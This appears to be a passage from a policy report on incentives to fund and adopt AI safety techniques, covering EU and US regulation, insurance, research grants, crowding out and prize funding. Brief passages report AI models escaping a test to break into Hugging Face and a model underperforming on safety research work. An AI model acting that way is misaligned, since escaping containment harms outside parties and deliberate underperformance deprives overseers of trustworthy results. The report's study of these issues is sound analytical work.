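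Disclosure rules require a company to describe what it does. They are cheap to comply with, but they change little unless customers, investors or courts react to the disclosures. The disclosures can still help outside researchers, who know little about how well developers' filters work.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. In principle, this gives the company a reason to use any technique that prevents the harm, whoever owns it. But it can also discourage the company from looking for faults that a court might later hold against it.

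The table gives a rough judgement of how strong a reason each kind of rule provides.

| Kind of rule | To develop a technique | To test it | To adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a technique | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Sets a result | Some | Some | Strong |
| Requires disclosure | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Liability after harm | Weak | Weak | Some |

### Europe's code of practice

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter must identify a model's risks, test the model, and decide whether the risks are acceptable under criteria the developer sets itself. If they are not, it must add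 safeguards or hold the model back. It must report all this to the EU's AI Office before release, and must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible.

The tests must meet at least the "state of the art", which the chapter defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever developers accept as most effective. This difference matters for a technique that nobody owns, because a university can advance the forefront of research without persuading any company to accept the technique.

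The chapter is less strict about safeguards, which only have to be "appropriate". That can mean best practice, the state of the art or something newer. The chapter lists eight examples, starting with filtering training data, but a developer may choose other safeguards. The preamble adds that developers will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk.

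A developer that keeps its weights private could argue that screening questions and answers is enough. An open-weight developer would find that harder to argue, because the code requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as retraining, taking into account how the company releases the model. Filtering resists retraining much better than the alternatives O'Brien and colleagues tested, so the code gives open-weight developers an indirect reason to filter.

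The chapter also mentions some of the research that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. It lists model organisms as a way to test for risks, and collusion or conflict between AI systems as a possible source of risk. It mentions mathematical safety guarantees as a possible safeguard. Listing a subject doesn't oblige anyone to fund research on it, but a developer would find it harder to justify ignoring collusion between agents.

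The legal duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027. The Commission can now examine a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a developer with $5 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be $150 million, three times the $50 million in sales it might lose each year by filtering too aggressively. Such a fine could change a company's decision about filtering, but the AI Office would first have to show that the law required filtering in that case.

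Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The office may struggle to examine the answers closely, because its evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Signing the code is also optional. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) records that Meta refused, saying the code could hold back AI innovation in Europe. Meta must still obey the AI Act but can show its compliance in other ways.

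### Who decides what the state of the art is

Neither the Act nor the code explains how a safety measure comes to count as state of the art. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) proposes three criteria. Developers must be able to use the measure now, its benefits must justify its burden, and outsiders must be able to check that it works. The AI Office would decide whether a measure qualifies, with help from independent scientists, and anyone could submit evidence.

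Filtering is cheap enough to do well on the first two criteria, but the third is a problem. Without a full-scale test, a developer could say that filtering remains unproven for a model like its own. Regulators couldn't confidently reject that argument until someone paid for the test, which would cost perhaps $900 million. Similarly, the FDA normally adds a new use to a drug's label only after someone applies for it.

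The duty may discourage a developer from paying for the proof. If the developer expected filtering to cost it $50 million a year in sales, a successful test would oblige it to accept that loss. A developer that already filters has the opposite incentive, because a common rule would impose the same costs on its competitors. Both kinds of developer are therefore likely to argue for standards they already meet.

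Thirteen independent experts drafted the European code with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*. HackerOne runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to report faults. It asked the drafters to include bug bounties, and the final chapter lists them as an example of how to monitor a model after release. No company has the same reason to campaign for a technique it can't sell. But filtering is also on the list of safeguards, so a technique can get into a code without a vendor's support.

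Much of the code followed what companies had already promised. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the code with companies' own documents and found similar statements from at least five companies for most of the measures. This suggests the code required little new spending from the most careful developers, though it may still affect the others. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expects it to push companies towards measurably safer practices. It could also stop a developer from quietly dropping a promise when competition gets tougher. Both effects spread or preserve existing techniques but don't fund new ones.

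### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, about 30 times what Moonshot used for K2. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, by means such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers must publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or notify the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The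 law also protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 requires a developer to have a safety plan, but doesn't specify how safe a model has to be or which techniques to use. The plan has to explain how the developer takes account of official standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which gives the developer little reason to try a technique that its competitors don't use. Because the developer must follow its own plan, it may also prefer to promise little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a developer that would lose $50 million in sales by filtering its data as promised might find it cheaper to break the promise, if it didn't mind the bad publicity.

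The reports could still help researchers and funders, who need to know which safeguards fail. Gao describes what can happen without prompt reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post. But SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and a full description of a filter could easily count as one.

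### The bills before Congress

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans and Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the government issue emergency orders to restrict a dangerous model. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. At that maximum, the penalty for a single violation would exceed a $50 million loss of sales within six days.

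Compulsory audits would create paying customers for tests that developers otherwise have little reason to buy. The quality of the tests would depend on who chooses the auditors and what standard the auditors have to meet. The FRONTIER Act would license the auditors.

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October, and the company confirmed that it had been showing the draft to members of Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more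 than $1 billion in damage.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites a lawyer's prediction that auditors under Anthropic's draft bill would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Thorough tests cost more and are more likely to delay a release, so without a minimum standard, the companies paying for audits would have good reason to choose weaker tests. The bill would also give the Commerce Department no power to set standards later for auditors or safe models, so Congress would have to pass another law to make a newly proven technique compulsory. Hashim still thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

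Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. Both bills would override state laws on catastrophic risk, including SB 53. A weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws would reduce the demand for safety techniques, though a developer might reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty state rules.

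Neither bill seems close to passing. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Talks on a Senate bill stalled later that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

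If regulators don't know which techniques work, they could leave the choice to companies and make them pay for the harm they cause. This incentive is weaker for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the $50 billion company in the earlier example had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing its $500 billion disaster. A technique that removed the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $50 million to the company. If the technique cost $100 million a year, the company would not use it, even if courts always traced the harm correctly.

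Trout suggests making developers buy insurance. If the law required $100 billion of cover, an insurer that knew about the technique could cut the company's premium by about $100 million a year. This discount and the $50 million the company saves by protecting itself would more than pay for the technique. The discount is essential because a company that pays the same premium however it behaves has less reason to be careful once insured.

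Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. A mutual could solve part of the spillover problem. If it covered five developers that each ran the risk above, the technique would save it about $500 million a year, so it would have a reason to pay for research that no member would fund alone and to share the results with all of them. Even if filtering had only a 50% chance of removing the risk, the expected savings would cover a $900 million test in about four years.

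Insurers have funded safety research and enforced safety rules in other industries, but Trout also cites cases in which they charged too little to win customers or accepted paperwork as proof of safety. A mutual with a monopoly wouldn't have to compete for customers, but it would still have to price disasters that have never happened, and the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it. At the rates above, the five developers would pay about $500 million a year in premiums, so a single $100 billion claim would use up 200 years of premiums. A government or a group of large insurers would have to cover claims the mutual couldn't pay, and would also need to check its work.

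Trout does not expect such an insurer to emerge unless the law requires one. The idea is promising because it would reward both testing and adoption, but only if the insurer covers harm to the public. A mutual that covered only customers' losses would mostly fund research that companies already have good reasons to do.

### Joint research and competition law

Developers can share costs without an insurer. If four of them split a $900 million test, each would pay $225 million. They already cooperate on a smaller scale. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a fund for independent safety research. But competitors have to be careful about what they agree to do together.

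*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines whether joint safety work could break American competition law. An agreement to pause development could look like a plan to restrict supply, and companies that exchange details of unreleased models could use that information to avoid competing. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what they would allow. Felstead notes that even an unfounded fear of legal action may deter companies from joint safety work.

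The fear of antitrust liability seems exaggerated for research alone. Under a 1984 law, American courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research project, and companies that notify the government in advance face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they lose an antitrust suit. A joint experiment on filtering, with published results, would be easy to defend. A private agreement that every company will use the filter would be riskier, because it could make every product slightly worse for some customers and leave them no alternative. Companies would not need that agreement if a law required the filter.

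### Why racing companies may want common rules

Bengio and colleagues also warn that competition can push developers to spend less time on testing and safeguards. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model of this problem by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, companies race to build AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, and money they spend on speed cannot go to safety. As more companies join the race, each spends a larger share on speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

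The model also explains why companies might continue a race they expect to leave them worse off. Suppose the winner gains 60 and a catastrophe costs every company 100, whether or not it raced. If two companies race, each has an even chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, so each expects to lose 10. If one drops out, the risk falls to 30 per cent. The company that left then expects to lose 30, and the other expects to gain 30. Both therefore keep racing, although both would be better off if neither did.

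In this situation, a company may sincerely want a rule that restrains it, provided the rule also restrains its competitors. It may want a rule requiring an unowned technique for the same reason. If every developer had to filter, customers could not switch to an unfiltered model, so the developer in the earlier example would keep most of its $50 million in sales and pay only for the filter, which costs $9 million or less.

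A company's support for regulation doesn't prove that it is in such a race. It may want a rule that it already meets and its competitors don't, or a weak federal law that replaces stronger state ones. The details of the bill it supports are better evidence of its motives than its support alone. The racing model is a theory, and it assumes that companies see an enormous prize in being first.

It also argues that limiting companies' computing power can make a race more dangerous when there are few competitors, because companies with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed. The researchers see some merit in a government-backed AI project that puts safety first, since private developers might respond by slowing down.

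### Weak methods and missing competitors

Opponents of regulation worry that the law will lock in methods that turn out to be weak, which could plausibly happen in AI safety. If lawmakers had required circuit breaking before researchers found that simple retraining undoes it, open-weight developers might still be paying for it and might have less reason to try filtering.

The European code reduces this danger by letting developers use any method that works at least as well. It also encourages precise methods, such as limiting help with biological weapons without damaging a model's knowledge of medicine. The code still needs to be kept up to date, and a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu recommends reviewing it regularly, such as every two years. Two years is a long time in AI, but more frequent changes would make it harder for companies to plan research that takes years.

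Regulation can also drive companies out of the market, as a very strict minimum standard does in Tsoy's model. Compliance costs fall hardest on small developers. A cost of $10 million a year would be 0.2 per cent of sales for a company with $5 billion in revenue and 20 per cent for one with $50 million. In the racing model, fewer competitors could make everyone safer. But a small company may be the one that tries an unfashionable safety method, and if it closed, a few large developers would decide which methods to try.

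Europe's code therefore allows simpler compliance for smaller companies, and SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties. These exceptions protect competition but leave a gap in safety coverage, because an open-weight model good enough to help with a weapon is just as dangerous when its developer is small and has low revenue.

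## The Alignment Project and other public grants for AI safety

Governments can also pay for neglected research themselves, as Britain did with the RECOVERY drug trial. Its main attempt to do this for AI safety is the Alignment Project, a fund that the AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with £15 million. The fund supports research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend, and on stopping them from causing harm if they don't.

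### How the institute chose 60 projects

Universities, nonprofits and companies could all apply. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, gave them six weeks to send in an outline. The institute planned to shortlist teams within a week, then give each one a month to improve its proposal with help from a sponsor.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the institute announced grants for 60 projects in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, though individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

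About one in 13 applicants received a grant. Many of the other proposals may have been weak, but if even a tenth of them deserved an average-sized grant, the institute would have needed another £33 million.

The fund's backers include governments, charities and companies. Canada and Australia contributed through their AI safety institutes, alongside charities such as Schmidt Sciences and British research agencies. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services have supported the fund since its launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon contributed free cloud computing.

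### Would a company have paid?

Four of the funded projects show how far the fund reached beyond what companies would do anyway.

- Scientist AI: LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language. The system also keeps track of how trustworthy its information is. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little tendency as possible to pursue aims of its own.
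- Rules and memory: economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users, and what it should remember or deliberately forget.
- A more predictable optimiser: an optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce good models, but nobody can say in advance which of many possible solutions they will settle on. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing one whose results should follow a known probability distribution.
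- A theory of misalignment: Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, is working out a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each of the four reasons to pay applies.

| Project | Exclusive use | More useful product | Reputation and liability | Regulation | Would a company have funded it? |
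|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Weak | Some | Weak | Weak | Parts of it |
| Rules and memory | Weak | Some | Weak | Weak | Parts of it |
| Predictable optimiser | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak | Probably, once early tests succeeded |
| Theory of misalignment | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Probably not |

The optimiser has the clearest commercial value. The Stanford team will also test whether a related change to the model speeds up training, and a 5 per cent saving on a $900 million training run would be worth $45 million. A company could also keep such a method secret. But it might not try an unproven idea until somebody else had shown that it worked, so the grant may still have paid for a stage that companies would skip.

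Companies would probably like a chatbot that can separate fact from opinion, which is one aim of Scientist AI. They have less reason to want a system with almost no goals of its own, because they make money from agents that carry out long tasks.

By these ratings, most of the money went to work that companies would have neglected at least in part. This was intentional, since UK AISI says it chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. However, the institute picked out three of these four projects to illustrate the range of its grants, and its other grants may be more or less commercial.

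### What came after the first round

The government promised a second round when it announced the grants in February 2026, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect it that summer. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to run other academic grant programmes. No direct successor appears to have opened by early December.

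In October the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, but the announcement reserved none of it for outside researchers.

The closest thing to a replacement is Resolution, a privately funded nonprofit now led by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the fund opened. Resolution started work on alignment in June 2026 and a month later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder behind the new generic drug fund. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need.

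Resolution went from its first conversation with the funder to a confirmed grant in six weeks, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening to announcing its awards. But Resolution will spend most of the money on its own staff and computing and has only a small budget for outside research. An economist with a good idea about AI could apply to the Alignment Project without changing jobs. A single round of grants gives such people little reason to move into the field, because they cannot count on a second grant when the first runs out.

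### The size of public and private funding

Philanthropy has grown much faster than government grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, compared with about $35 million for the entire Alignment Project.

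The Coefficient totals include computer security and efforts to bring people into the field, and some grants cover more than one year. Redwood Research, for example, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* used a narrower definition and counted only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects from the same funder in 2024. By that measure, the British fund was large when it opened.

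Other sources are smaller or harder to count. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, gave more than $5 million to one group of 11 grantees, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's original nonprofit under a new name, has promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience". The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* notes that the foundation has not said how quickly it will spend the money. The safety of AI models is only one of the foundation's four areas, so it is unclear how much of the money will reach safety researchers.

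Companies rarely say what they spend on safety. The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter.

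If half of that $10 billion went to research and development, the safety share would be about $300 million a quarter, or $23 million a week. The Alignment Project's funding would then cover about a week and a half of one company's safety computing. The funding would cover three weeks if research and development took 25% of the spending, and one week if it took 75%.

This comparison is very rough because it extends one week's estimate over a whole quarter and leaves out salaries. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety, which may include work that mainly makes Claude more reliable for customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators enough access to monitor such figures. Still, governments clearly cannot match the companies' budgets with grants on anything like the present scale,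 so it matters a great deal which research they fund.

### Crowding out

Suppose a government grants £10 million for research on making chatbots follow instructions, and AI companies respond by cutting £8 million from their own spending on the same problem. The grant has added only £2 million of research. Economists call this crowding out. A £10 million grant for a subject that companies ignore would add the full £10 million, and would be the better choice even if each pound of research did only a quarter as much good.

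A 2026 forum post, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, explains why companies might make such cuts. It assumes a company funds safety research until another dollar spent on it would bring no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on making models more capable. If outsiders do some of the safety research for free, the company gains less from doing more of it, so it moves money to capabilities.

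In the simplest case, outside research is a perfect substitute for the company's own. A company that had planned to spend £20 million on a subject would respond to a £10 million grant for outside research by cutting its own spending by £10 million, so the grant would add nothing to the total. If the company had planned to spend only £3 million, it could cut only that much, and the grant would add £7 million. A funder can therefore limit crowding out by choosing subjects on which companies spend little.

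The post therefore advises funders to avoid research that an AI company might produce within a few months anyway. It recommends funding more ambitious alignment research, political campaigning and methods for checking whether countries are obeying an AI treaty instead.

The post also considers several objections. Some companies may spend money on safety for reasons other than profit, and people who care about preventing a disaster may do better work than people who only want good scores on a safety test. If a company really puts humanity's interests first, saving it money could even be a benefit. Political campaigning may also be offset, because technology companies can respond with more lobbying, though the post replies that this would at least cost them money.

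A second argument in the post is harder to accept. When an AI system causes an alarming incident, companies and governments do more about safety, incidents become rarer, and concern fades. Research that prevents small incidents might therefore achieve little in the long run, or even do slight harm if a bigger scare would have led to a treaty. The post says companies saw much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. But incidents can hurt people and might not stay small, and the post concedes that governments may do too little or too much in response.

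Companies could also take more risks because safety research has made their systems seem safer. *Notes on risk compensation* discusses this effect, though its author cautioned in the comments that a model containing only this effect would be unrealistic.

Nobody appears to have measured how much AI safety grants displace research that companies would otherwise do. Funders can ask applicants whether their work would happen without a grant. UK AISI did this in an earlier £5 million scheme, the Challenge Fund, which asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding" (*Grants*). But applicants have a strong incentive to say their research meets this condition. Funders would learn more by checking which subjects companies already publish on and hire for.

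### Paying for research that companies also do

A grant can be worthwhile even if it displaces company research and total research spending doesn't rise, because the researchers can publish what they find. If a company would have kept the same method secret, publishing it lets the company's competitors use it too.

Independence is another good reason for public grants, especially for safety tests, which companies may make too easy for their own models. OpenAI itself argues for a "robust, diverse, independent ecosystem" of researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, where it explains its contribution to the British fund. The institute, not OpenAI, chooses which researchers receive that money.

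Company fellowships offer less independence than public grants. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes how Anthropic gives outside researchers money, mentoring and computing, and says they typically publish their work. This support has led to useful studies, including some on teams of AI agents. But a researcher who hopes for a job or another fellowship may hesitate to embarrass the company.

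Public funds have their own conflicts of interest. UK AISI lists Bengio as an expert adviser to the Alignment Project, and his nonprofit received one of the project's grants. This doesn't mean he influenced the award, but funders in a small field will often need advice from people whose organisations are applying for money.

### What a grant cannot buy

A researcher with ordinary paid access to a commercial model can send it questions and read its answers, but needs the model's weights or the company's cooperation to study what happens inside it or change how it was trained. The Alignment Project can give grantees credits for cloud computing and commercial models, but it can't make a company hand over weights.

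The AI researcher David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many researchers conclude they have to work in industry. According to the article, access varies even there, and some employees report having little more than academics. Outsiders can fully examine open-weight models, and Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in training credits for safety research on them. But researchers can't learn from a finished open-weight model what would have happened if its developer had filtered the training data.

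The other limit is the cost of computing. The Alignment Project's largest grant, £1 million, would easily pay for a pair of filtered and unfiltered models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, which would cost about $110,000. A pair the size of Kimi K2 would cost about $11 million. A full test of filtering would require a second leading-scale model, which would cost about 25 times the entire fund. Even Resolution, with its much larger grant, says it will do "no large training runs".

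Companies could help outsiders more without spending much cash. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. That is seven times the Alignment Project's budget, although credits probably cost a company less to provide than their face value. A government could ask companies to support safety research in a similar way, preferably with deeper access than credits usually provide.

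A government could also require developers to reserve some of their computing for safety research, which would provide far more than grants can. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models where this computing should come from. Taking it from customers makes their service slower or worse but doesn't delay more capable models. Taking it from capability research delays those models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better AI. Gan finds that the computing should come only from customers if the new models would improve their service enough. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research.

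In Gan's main example, taking computing from customers early on lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. The starting risks are assumptions, and so is the amount by which extra computing improves safety. The model is more useful for comparing the two sources than for predicting how many disasters either would prevent.

### When AI does some of the research

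Grants could fund more research if AI did some of the work. A grant of £450,000 pays three researchers £75,000 a year for two years. If AI agents let one person do the same work in that time, £300,000 would be left for computing. Resolution is planning along these lines because it thinks current models can make real progress on the theory of alignment.

AI companies will probably save more than outsiders, since they don't pay list prices for their own models and can use them before release. Work done by AI agents also needs careful checking. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on work presented as safety research. A funder that replaced most of its researchers with AI agents might not notice such a drop.

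### What a public trial of safety techniques would need

Results from separate grants tend to be hard to compare because each team chooses its own model, attacks and tests. A shared trial could compare several techniques under the same conditions, as the RECOVERY trial did with drugs, but no institute appears to run one. AISI tests new AI systems, but testing a finished model doesn't show which of the developer's techniques made it safer. *Deep Ignorance* came closer to such a trial by comparing filtering with circuit breaking, but it was a single study of small models.

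The organisers would start with identical copies of one model, apply each technique to some of them, and leave others unchanged for comparison. Because training results vary partly by chance, they might use three copies for each technique and three for comparison. Testing four techniques in separate trials would then need 24 copies, while a single trial with a shared comparison group would need 15.

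Many techniques, such as adversarial training, can start from a finished model, which costs almost nothing to copy. Filtering is more expensive because it requires training from scratch. Three filtered models the size of Kimi K2 would cost about $16 million, provided a developer could supply matching unfiltered ones. That is roughly a tenth of the £120 million AISI is due to receive.

A common protocol would specify the measurements before the trial began. The most important would be how much dangerous help an attacker could get from each model with a set amount of time and money. Others would cover the model's ordinary abilities and the cost of using the technique. The attackers should work independently of the techniques' inventors. They should also know which technique they are facing, because a safeguard that works only while it is secret won't protect an open-weight model for long.

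The hardest part would be finding developers to host the trial. The organisers could begin with open-weight models without anyone's permission. AISI has priority access to leading closed models, but it would need a developer's agreement to retrain one. The developer could run the experiments on its own computers under AISI's supervision, so it wouldn't have to share the weights.

A developer might still refuse because it fears that a successful technique would become compulsory or that a bad result would be used against it in court. The organisers could pay for the computing and report results by technique, without ranking companies. Lawmakers could also limit the use of trial results in lawsuits, as long as this didn't protect a company that ignored a danger the trial had revealed.

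The organisers would have to publish failures as well as successes. They could register every technique in advance and give neither its inventor nor the host a veto over publication. They could still withhold details that would help someone attack a model already in use. Publishing a clear failure could keep every developer from wasting resources on a useless safeguard, but no single company has much reason to do so. The organisers would also need to repeat the trial as models improved, using the same protocol to see which techniques had stopped working.

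## Prizes and purchase commitments

Researchers in the Alignment Project keep their grants whether or not their ideas work. Under pull funding, such as a prize, they would have to pay for the research themselves and would get their money back only if it succeeded. A prize can reward work on a technique that nobody owns, because the winner doesn't have to charge anyone for using it.

### How large a prize has to be

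Suppose a safety project costs $20 million and has a 20 per cent chance of success. A team that cares only about money will try it if

prize × chance of winning > cost

so the prize has to be at least $100 million. Delay raises the figure. If the team spends its money now, expects to win in five years and has investors who want a return of 10 per cent a year, it needs a prize of about $161 million.

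Competition also raises the required prize, because several teams may succeed but only one can win. If five equally good teams enter and their chances are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, but each team has only a 13.4 per cent chance of winning. The prize then has to be about $149 million, even without any delay. On average the funder will pay out $100 million, the same as for five grants of $20 million.

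A prize therefore saves money when researchers know more about their chances than the funder does, but not in general. A prize of just over $100 million would attract a team that thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of success and deter one that thinks it has a 5 per cent chance, whereas both would accept a grant.

Contestants sometimes spend far more in total than the prize is worth. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private spacecraft, and 26 teams together spent more than $100 million trying to win it. But those teams could also hope to build a business on their spacecraft, whereas the inventor of a safety technique that no one owns could expect some fame but very little business from it.

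The funder also has to describe the result precisely enough that people can agree on whether someone has achieved it, and researchers have to believe that the money will still be there years later. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund listed several AI alignment problems that it thought deserved prizes, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The fund collapsed later that year, so a team that had spent its own money solving one of those problems would have had no funder to pay the prize.

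### The commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines

The largest test of pull funding in global health was an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets a set standard. In 2007 Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. At the time, the World Health Organization estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries.

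*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the problem that the donors wanted to solve, which economists call a hold-up problem. A company that builds a vaccine factory to supply poor countries has to spend the money before it agrees a price. Once the factory exists, buyers can push the price down, and the company may have to accept one that barely covers its running costs. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none.

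The donors dealt with it by fixing the terms in advance. A company had to promise a certain number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it got a share of the $1.5 billion proportional to its share of the 200 million doses poor countries were expected to need each year. An independent committee checked each vaccine against a published specification, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme. The World Bank guaranteed the donors' money, so companies did not have to trust six separate donors to keep paying.

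In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. Each company received this money as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its supply.

Tying the money to the number of doses a company promised to supply mattered. If the donors had just paid a bonus on every dose, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, though more slowly.

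Gavi (2020) estimated that by the end of 2020 the scheme would have reached more than 225 million children and prevented over 700,000 deaths. Sixty lower-income countries had introduced the vaccine, and 48 per cent of children in the countries Gavi supports were getting it, slightly more than the world average. The Serum Institute of India had just become the third supplier, charging $2 a dose. The three companies have promised more than 1.65 billion doses in all, with deliveries continuing until 2029.

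### Were the vaccines already nearly finished?

These figures show what the vaccines achieved, but some of it would have happened without the commitment. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 but was too expensive for poor countries. Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the money, and the charity regards most of this as a subsidy to two large companies. The companies also expanded production too cautiously. Between 2012 and 2014 shortages delayed the vaccine in 23 countries, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

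Gavi's own evaluations support the central criticism. Two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development when the donors chose pneumococcus. Gavi's first published outcomes evaluation found that the commitment had "very little influence" on research, and the final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up any new vaccine. In 2020 a Gavi director said that the commitment had "achieved everything it set out to do", although speeding up research was one of its stated aims.

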